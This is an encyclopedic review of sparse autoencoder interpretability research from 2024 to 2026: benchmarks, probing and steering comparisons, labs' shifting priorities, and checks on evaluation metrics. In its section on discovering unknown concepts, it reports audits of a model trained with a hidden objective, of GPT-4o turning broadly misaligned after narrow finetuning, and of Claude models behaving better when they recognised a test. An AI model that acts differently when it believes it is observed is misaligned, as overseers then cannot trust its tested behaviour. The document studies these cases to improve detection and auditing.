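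### Gemma Scope

Other researchers could check and extend DeepMind's work more easily, because anyone can download the Gemma models. In the summer of 2024, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs covering every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and some layers of the largest version. Academic groups could rarely afford to train so many SAEs themselves, and sharing a set allowed them to compare results on the same latents.

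Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. It also included transcoders, which learn to imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. DeepMind released it even though its researchers had reported disappointing results with SAEs on a practical task earlier that year.

### How the labs published their work

In 2023, Cunningham's group posted its results on forums before turning them into a paper. The labs mostly wrote the paper first. In LessWrong's index *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, the entries for Gated SAEs, TopK and JumpReLU are posts that take a minute to read and mainly announced a finished paper.

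| Work | Forum or company website | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Gated SAEs | LessWrong, 25 April 2024 | April 2024 |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Transformer Circuits Thread, 21 May 2024 | May 2026 |
| TopK and the GPT-4 SAE | LessWrong, 6 June 2024 | June 2024 |
| JumpReLU SAEs | LessWrong, 19 July 2024 | July 2024 |
| BatchTopK SAEs | LessWrong, 20 July 2024 | December 2024 |

The forums still mattered for early results and discussion. On 19 April 2024, six days before the Gated SAE announcement, DeepMind's interpretability team posted *Progress Update #1*, a set of notes that might not have made papers by themselves. One covered steering models with SAEs, and another covered using Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, to interpret latents. The team also reported that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and then discarding its small activations can be better than training it with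 a strong penalty. Gao and colleagues found the same thing independently and cited the post. This finding is also a possible objection to Gated SAEs, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged that discarding small activations might close part of the gap between ReLU and Gated SAEs with little downside.

Glen Taggart posted a similar threshold method, ProLU, on LessWrong on 23 April, two days before the Gated SAE announcement. In its paper, the DeepMind team credited Taggart with early improvements from parallel work and said that the agreement gave it more confidence in its own results. The announcement drew 38 comments, far more than any of the replication posts of 2023.

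Some of this work then went through peer review. NeurIPS accepted the Gated SAE paper in 2024, and ICLR accepted OpenAI's in 2025. Gemma Scope appeared at BlackboxNLP, a workshop that NLP researchers founded in 2018 to analyse language models, so at least one lab had begun to publish where that older community would see it. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) cites the Matryoshka paper as an ICML 2025 paper.

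*Scaling Monosemanticity* stayed on Anthropic's website for two years before the company put it on arXiv. The arXiv version has largely the same text but adds an abstract, which says that the list of features is incomplete and that the team lacks rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features "faithfully capture model computations". In the original, these caveats appeared only in the limitations near the end.

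## Tests on practical tasks and against simpler methods, from 2024

By mid-2024, researchers could make SAEs larger, sparser and more accurate, but they still had no good way to tell whether the latents were the right ones. Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged this problem in their work on Claude 3 Sonnet. One way around it was to train SAEs on small models whose features were already known. Another was to test whether an SAE did a useful task better than a simpler method, instead of judging whether its latents looked interpretable.

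### Board games with known answers

Researchers had used linear probes to show that a small language model trained only on lists of Othello moves keeps track of the board. The probes predicted each square's state from a weighted sum of the model's activations. This made the model a useful test for SAEs, which ought to find the same states. In March 2024, Robert Huben reported on LessWrong that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 board-state features, each standing for one square in one state.

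The problem may have been the board features rather than the SAE's training. Each square is always either empty or occupied by one of the two players, so one of its three features is active at every move. This means 60 of the 180 features are active at any time, while SAEs are designed on the assumption that only a few are. But a language model may also keep track of many things at once, and nobody has a comparable list of its features to check an SAE against.

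Later in 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEs on models that had learned chess or Othello. For each property of the board, they found the latent that predicted it best, then averaged these latents' scores to get a measure called coverage. They also tested how much of the board they could reconstruct from latents that almost never fired wrongly. Their new training method, p-annealing, replaces the L1 penalty with $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowers $p$ from 1 during training, which gradually brings the penalty closer to L0. P-annealing improved the results, but even the best SAEs did worse than linear probes, which, unlike the SAEs, had the advantage of learning from labelled boards.

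### The part that SAEs leave out

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee measured how much SAE reconstruction errors changed GPT-2 small's predictions. Gurnee replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the true activations. The reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, which suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something the model used.

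Random directions were a weak comparison because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a purely random error doesn't reflect this. In October 2024, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the test with random errors that better matched the statistics of real activations. The SAE's errors were not unusually damaging compared with these.

Inserting an SAE still made a model much worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a model with one of the best SAEs inserted into its residual stream usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. OpenAI had reported about a tenth for GPT-4. Bushnaq thought few outsiders realised this, because papers gave the loss on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because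 reducing the loss takes more compute the lower it already is. Studying how latents in different layers work together would also require several SAEs at once, which could degrade the model further.

Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind basically agreed, though Nanda said that the right scaling curve for a model is usually hard to find and that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

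### Removing a known bias

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues released in March 2024, applied SAEs to the practical task of finding the latents that cause a given output and tracing how earlier latents influence later ones. The resulting diagram includes each SAE's reconstruction error as a separate part, so whatever the SAE missed can still affect the output.

The job was to repair a biased classifier. Suppose someone wants to tell professors' biographies from nurses', but all the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women. A classifier can then get every training example right by looking at gender, and nothing in the labels shows that this is wrong. Marks and colleagues removed the unwanted cue with a technique called SHIFT:

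1. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations, using the biased data.
2. They found the latents that most affected its decisions.
3. A person read the texts that activated each of these latents and marked the ones that were about gender.
4. They switched those latents off.

The classifier then relied much less on gender and recognised professions much better in balanced data. This required human judgement about the latents, but no labelled examples that separated gender from profession.

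A simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later did well on the same task. In a 2025 forum discussion, Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and was less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. Marks still thought the principle was sound, because almost no other technique can remove a known cue without data that isolates it. A commenter doubted that people would often lack such data, since anyone willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could work on creating the data instead.

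### SAEBench

Each of these tests used its own models and its own SAEs, so the results were hard to compare. Karvonen and colleagues collected several tests in SAEBench, a public set of benchmarks that they presented at ICML in 2025. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls it the standard way to evaluate SAEs. Its main measurements are:

| Metric | What it measures |
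|---|---|
| Core metrics | Sparsity, reconstruction error and the effect of the reconstruction on the model's predictions |
| Autointerpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a description when a latent will fire |
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents can classify known concepts such as language or profession, on five datasets |
| Feature absorption | How often a latent for a general concept stays silent because a narrower latent has taken over |
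| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How much bias disappears from a deliberately biased probe when researchers switch off the latents for the unwanted cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one class harms only that class's probe |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing related facts |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents can remove dangerous knowledge and leave other knowledge intact |

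Absorption is a side effect of training SAEs for sparsity. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both are active on "short", so an accurate description uses two latents. An SAE can use only one by adding the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short". Its latent for words that start with S then activates on "sun" and "sea" but not on "short". Someone who read only the texts that activated this latent would not notice the error, because they would not see the cases it missed.

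SCR automates the SHIFT test. TPP applies the same idea to classes that are not confounded with one another. If switching off the latents most important to the "nurse" probe lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points and lowers the accuracy of the probes for other professions by 2, the score is 18 points, the difference between the two drops. A high score means that the SAE represents nurses with latents that are largely separate from those for other professions. RAVEL tests whether facts can be separated in a similar way. For example, an edit might have to change the country in which the model places a city without changing the city's language.

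Karvonen and colleagues ran the tests on a large set of SAEs of different designs and found that better reconstruction at the same sparsity did not reliably bring better results on the other metrics. Labs had mostly chosen their designs by that measure. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on it but were much better at keeping concepts separate, and their advantage grew with size. But the scores are noisy, and Chanin later advised against using SCR and TPP at all.

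SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, so an SAE can score highest on every test and still be less useful than a method that doesn't use one.

### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for probing, which has practical uses such as detecting unsafe requests. There was reason to expect SAEs to help when good data is scarce. If a concept has its own latent, a probe that uses only a few latents has little opportunity to learn noise.

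The team collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another. It used Gemma 2 9B with SAEs from DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, it chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those latents. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on PCA components, nearest neighbours, decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network, all using the raw activations.

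The researchers measured success by AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They tested whether someone with the five baselines would gain anything from also having SAE probes. For each task, this person picks the method with the best AUC on validation data and uses it on new test data. If the best baseline scores 0.90 on both sets, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation but 0.88 on the test, access to SAEs lowers the result from 0.90 to 0.88. The researchers did not simply count how often an SAE probe scored best, because someone who tries enough methods will sometimes win by luck.

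With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, and tried four:

- **Little data.** Training sets ranged from 2 to 1,024 examples.
- **Unbalanced classes.** Between 5% and 95% of the examples were "yes".
- **Wrong labels.** The team flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
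- **Changed inputs.** On eight tasks, the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

SAE probes did not improve average performance in the first two conditions. With wrong labels or changed inputs, the validation data was no longer reliable, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe performed worse on average in both of these conditions.

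A latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the team translated the text into French, because it responded to the English phrase and did not fire on the French one at all. A person reading its top examples would have labeled it "living room", and only the translation showed that the label was too broad.

Anthropic's researchers had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary probes on a biology task. Their probes took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni's group had used only the last token. When the group copied this method, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when the group also improved the baseline by training a probe that learned which tokens to attend to. Most of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes that used the whole text with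 baselines that didn't, or that combined the tokens badly.

SAEs helped find problems in two datasets, but so did ordinary logistic regression. One SAE latent fired on ungrammatical sentences and often conflicted with the labels of CoLA, a well-known test of grammar. Many of those labels were wrong, and a majority vote of three large language models differed from 25% of them. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent for punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. The team could find the same problems with logistic regression by looking at the examples where its predictions differed from the labels or the tokens on which it was most active.

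The group's views changed as its tests improved. In a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, it called its results "substantially more negative" than those it had posted a few months earlier. It also tested eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found at most a slight improvement over time, which was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues published the paper at ICML 2025 and described it as one carefully tested data point, not a case against SAEs in general, since even a perfect list of a model's features might help only a little with probing.

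### Steering and AxBench

Feature steering had produced the most famous SAE result, a version of Claude that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A user can also make a chatbot talk about a bridge by asking it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, finetuning and several other ways of changing activations.

They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and sampled 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Every concept therefore had a latent that supposedly stood for it. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote example responses, and the methods that needed labelled data got 144 training examples. One of these methods, difference in means, only has to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. To steer, one adds a multiple of the result to the model's activations:

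$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha w .$$

There were two tests. In concept detection, each method had to tell texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't, including some that used a related word in a different sense. In steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

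$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. Babbling about bridges instead of answering the question gets nothing. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

The averages over both models were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
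|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light finetuning of activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (light finetuning of weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's new method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, with the latent chosen using labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

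The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that more than four in five of the SAE's answers scored zero on at least one criterion. Difference in means scored higher with far less computation, and prompting scored higher than both.

When Wu and colleagues ignored the published descriptions and used the training examples to pick the best latent for each concept, the SAE's detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Many latents could evidently detect the concepts, but the descriptions identified the wrong ones. Even then, the SAE only matched a classifier that counts words. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering, so a latent that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily produce it. The gap was larger for the linear probe, which had almost the best detection score but one of the worst steering scores.

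Wu and colleagues blamed the SAE's poor performance partly on the automatic descriptions, which often focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation on Gemma 2 9B in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents by matching them with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A latent was a good match for a tag if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They then discarded latents that had little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. These latents steered almost as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting.

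This result corrects AxBench, but the two studies tested different things. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts and measured how well an SAE could produce them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the latents that looked most promising. Their result shows that an SAE contains some good steering directions, but a user who wants a particular concept may not find one for it. They also argue that prompting is an unfair baseline, because companies train language models specifically to follow instructions. That objection matters for judging SAEs as science, but not for someone who only wants to control a model.

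Other comparisons of steering have found results similar to AxBench's. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

### DeepMind lowers its priority

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. In a forum post in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why the team had decided to put SAE research aside. They also reported the team's own test on a practical task.

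The task was to recognise when a user intends harm, even if the request is disguised. For training, the team mixed harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and ways of making harmful-looking prompts harmless. The researchers expected SAE probes to do well there, because a probe built on a few real concepts should not depend on accidental features of the training data.

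A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. Single latents did much worse. Probes on around 20 latents were almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that its SAEs captured too little about conversations, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap.

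The SAE did not capture some of the information. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so the probe could use every latent at once. On new kinds of prompt, this probe's AUC was 0.048 lower than the ordinary probe's, and 0.039 lower with the chat-trained SAE.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell what had gone wrong. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and people may use the term for a mixture of many things. Or the model may have a single concept that the SAE failed to learn. Accidental features of the training data might also have their own latents, in which case using few latents gives no protection against them. They became less sure that even an ideal SAE should do best in this comparison.

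The team said this test alone would not have made it change course. It also cited results from Kantamneni and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues, and a failed attempt to use SAEs to remove knowledge about bioweapons from a model. The few successes against proper baselines seemed to be on niche tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code). The team argued that convincing uses should be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward. It concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be "a magic bullet" and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. But it did not call them useless, and recommended more work on their basic flaws and less on improving the sparsity curve.

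Several readers thought the test was unfair because a linear probe learns from labelled examples of the tested concept, while an SAE has to find concepts without labels. One commenter imagined a model with its own concept, "schmarmful" intent, which nearly always matches people's idea of harmful intent. An SAE that found this concept would describe the model correctly but lose to the probe. The commenter suggested testing SAEs on how well they predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of what people would say about the request.

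Marks made a related objection that even if an SAE found every concept in a model perfectly, there was no strong reason to expect classifiers based on a few of them to work better on new data. Marks thought a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use, as in SHIFT. A member of DeepMind's team replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that a close second place would have been fine, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

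### Discovering unknown concepts

All of these tests begin with a concept that somebody has already named, so researchers can usually collect examples of it and train a probe. In a 2025 position paper, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that SAEs are the wrong tool for acting on known concepts but a good one for discovering unknown ones. A probe for harmful intent will never reveal that a model also represents its situation as a test, but an SAE might, because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for.

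While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind noticed that one of the best latents for telling harmless requests from harmful ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed this before training any of their final probes, so the linear probe that later outperformed the SAE was trained on data the SAE had helped correct. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, although Kantamneni's group had found similar problems that way.

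Model audits are a more important test. In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other methods. However, Marks, who worked on the experiment, later noted that searching the training data by meaning, which requires access to the data but no SAE, was also a good way to find the answer.

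OpenAI published a stronger example in June 2025. Its researchers investigated why GPT-4o began to behave badly in general after finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. They found several SAE latents that had become more active after the finetuning, including one that responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this latent made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misbehaving model behave better. The researchers hadn't known beforehand to look for a "toxic persona", and these steering experiments tested the explanation separately from the texts that had suggested it.

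Anthropic did something similar before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. On prompts from its safety tests, some of the latents that had grown most during training represented fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed such representations, Claude misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good behaviour had apparently depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda listed this audit among the case studies that had influenced DeepMind's new direction.

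These cases are the best evidence for the discovery argument, but they are harder to judge than a comparison on 113 datasets. Nobody can count the problems that an SAE failed to reveal, and it is seldom clear whether investigators would have found the same thing by reading more transcripts. Marks also disagreed that discovery was the main use of interpretability, putting it at about 35% of the expected value. Marks expected most of the rest to come from detecting or removing kinds of thinking for which no one can collect clean examples. For instance, it may be hard to find data that distinguishes a model that outputs what is true from one that outputs what people believe.

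SAEs also have competition as a discovery tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) described a method that turns an activation into a written explanation instead of a list of latents. One copy of the language model writes the explanation, and another rebuilds the activation from it. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which Claude's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, AI agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without access to the training data. Kantamneni, who had co-led the critical study of SAE probes, and Marks, who had defended SAEs against DeepMind, both worked on the method.

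### How the labs use SAEs now

Anthropic still used SAEs for safety work in June 2026. Its researchers typically began with a transcript in which a model had behaved worryingly, looked for important latents active in it, then used those latents to monitor other transcripts or trace the causes of the behaviour. They found this unwieldy because even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of latent activations, and many of the latents represent only grammar or particular words.

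As one remedy, they averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. If 60 latents are active on each token, a turn of 500 tokens gives 30,000 activations to read, while an averaged SAE with the same sparsity gives 60. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, chose the averaged latents as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the latents to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with averaged latents, against 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text.

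By then, Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from the goal that had led it to SAEs. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may no longer be enough to catch bad behaviour. The team was also spending more time investigating real incidents. Its newer tools include the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer, without a dictionary of latents, to read the concepts at a model's intermediate layers.

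DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted in December 2025, Smith, Nanda and their colleagues described moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. They still released Gemma Scope 2 the same month.

OpenAI's plans are less clear. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with the interpretability start-up Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped develop the company's automatic descriptions of neurons.

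In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata challenges the original reason for using SAEs, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including a neuron that responded to both cat faces and cars. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues made a similar case for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They reported that the models' MLP neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. Cammarata calls the broader claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study a model's neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them.

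## Checks on the evaluation metrics themselves, 2025 and 2026

When Conjecture published its interim report in 2022, a commenter asked whether the method would also report features in data that had none. This mattered more once researchers began choosing between SAE designs based on small differences in benchmark scores. If an SAE can score well when there is little to find, or when it has hardly learned anything, a good score on a real model is weak evidence that the SAE has found real features.

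### Models with random weights

Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar test in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which kept the same numbers but destroyed what the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could make little sense of them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the text alone would. They judged the latents by eye, knowing which model each came from, but put them online so that readers could check.

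In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the comparison with automatic scores and much larger models. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each:

- the trained model
- the same model before any training
- two models with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix, one of which kept the trained token embeddings
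- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that the same word never looked the same twice

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens in a set of texts. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. The random versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Anthropic's result for a one-layer model fits this pattern.

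The scores hid a difference in what the latents represented. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If a share $p_t$ of the activation in a latent's top examples falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. High entropy is not a good sign by itself, because the control's latents also had high entropy but were meaningless. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and were also easy to describe.

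One latent in a random version of the largest model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Although the latent was trivial, Llama wrongly described it as responding to people or entities with authority over something.

A random network can produce readable latents because it can preserve sparsity already present in its input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but leaves $z$ as sparse as before, so an SAE can still find it. Heap and colleagues also suspected that random networks add sparsity. They passed toy data, generated with Conjecture's 2022 recipe, and Gaussian noise through a random MLP. SAEs could describe the two outputs almost equally sparsely, although only the toy data contained features. The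 group did not determine which effect mattered more in transformers.

Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which many readers could take as an attack on SAEs. The later title is about the metrics, which better matches what the experiment supports. The group states that it is not claiming SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Its result is also compatible with Anthropic's, since both teams found single-token latents in random models. Anthropic's researchers noticed that there was little else, but an average score hides this because it counts every easy single-token latent as a success. A test with known answers can also distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues mention that Karvonen's group had found that SAEs recovered much more of the structure of chess from trained models than from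 random ones.

### Random dictionaries

A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and made parts of the SAE random instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, the latents' directions were random and never changed. Only the encoder and biases could learn.
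- In the frozen encoder version, the input patterns that latents looked for were random. Their thresholds and directions could learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The restricted SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones. A soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on autointerpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. At one level of sparsity, the best single latent for a concept classified it with an accuracy of 0.70 in both the frozen-decoder SAE and the fully trained one. On RAVEL, the fact-editing test, the soft-frozen SAE sometimes scored higher than the fully trained one. The group concluded that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

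The conclusion is right, but the baselines are less random than they sound. Most of the near-ties involve the soft-frozen SAE. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. The tie in probing has a different explanation. Probing uses the latents' activations and ignores their directions, so freezing the decoder handicaps an SAE only indirectly.

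The SAEs with a frozen decoder and a frozen encoder explained 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, respectively, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder SAE's latents had autointerpretability scores above 0.7. That SAE still scored 0.65 in probing, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

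Chanin later ran six SAEBench tests on an SAE with random weights in both the encoder and decoder, adjusted to have the same L0 as a trained SAE. The random SAE did clearly worse on all six. Its autointerpretability score was 0.69, against 0.79 for the trained SAE, and its accuracy in probing with five latents was 0.74, against 0.86. So these metrics can detect a completely random dictionary, but their effective minimum is high enough that someone who saw only the 0.74 might well think the SAE had learned something.

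### Is there one right dictionary?

In 2022, Sharkey and colleagues expected SAEs that found the true features to agree with one another. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in January 2025 by training SAEs on the same data from different random starts. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents.

If two SAEs with 100,000 latents each share 30% of them, 30,000 latents appear in both and 140,000 appear in only one. The unshared latents may still be meaningful. For example, one run might divide text about dogs by breed, and another by whether the dog is a pet or a working animal. But a researcher who wants a list of a model's features and has trained only one SAE cannot tell which of its latents another run would have found.

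Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are canonical units, meaning a complete list of units that cannot be broken down further, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (ICLR 2025). To test for completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. To test whether latents could be broken down, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

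Like the latent for "the" in physics, the combined latent lets an SAE use fewer active latents. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete and large ones contain compounds, with no obviously correct size in between. Leask and colleagues suggested choosing the size that suits the task, or looking for canonical units another way. Their suggestion is close to Anthropic's description of dictionary size as a knob, but it doesn't assume the ideal set of features that Anthropic had conjectured.

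Feature absorption causes a different problem, because a latent can stay inactive when the feature it normally detects is present. Chanin, James Wilken-Smith and colleagues described absorption in 2024 and found it in hundreds of SAEs. Changing the SAEs' size or sparsity did not get rid of it. Suppose 1,000 words in a text start with S, but on 200 of them narrower latents, such as the one for "short", activate instead of the latent for S-words. Anyone using the S-word latent as a detector would conclude that those 200 words did not start with S. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent.

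### One description for many latents

A description can fit a latent perfectly without distinguishing it from other latents. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 latents that people had labelled by hand for Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits. There were only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", was given to 101 latents.

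McCann expressed this as a loss of information. Picking one latent out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_a$ latents have label $a$, then reading the label provides, on average,

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits. With four latents labelled A, A, B and C, one needs 2 bits to identify a latent. The label supplies 1.5 of them, because half the time it leaves two candidates. In the real collection, the labels supplied 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to choosing among about seven latents.

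Usual autointerpretability scores don't detect this. They test whether a description predicts when a latent fires, mostly against text where it doesn't fire, so the label "plural nouns" could score highly for all 101 latents. The people who labelled them sometimes noted differences, for example that one fired mainly in algebra and another in scientific text or code, but these notes are lost when others copy only the label.

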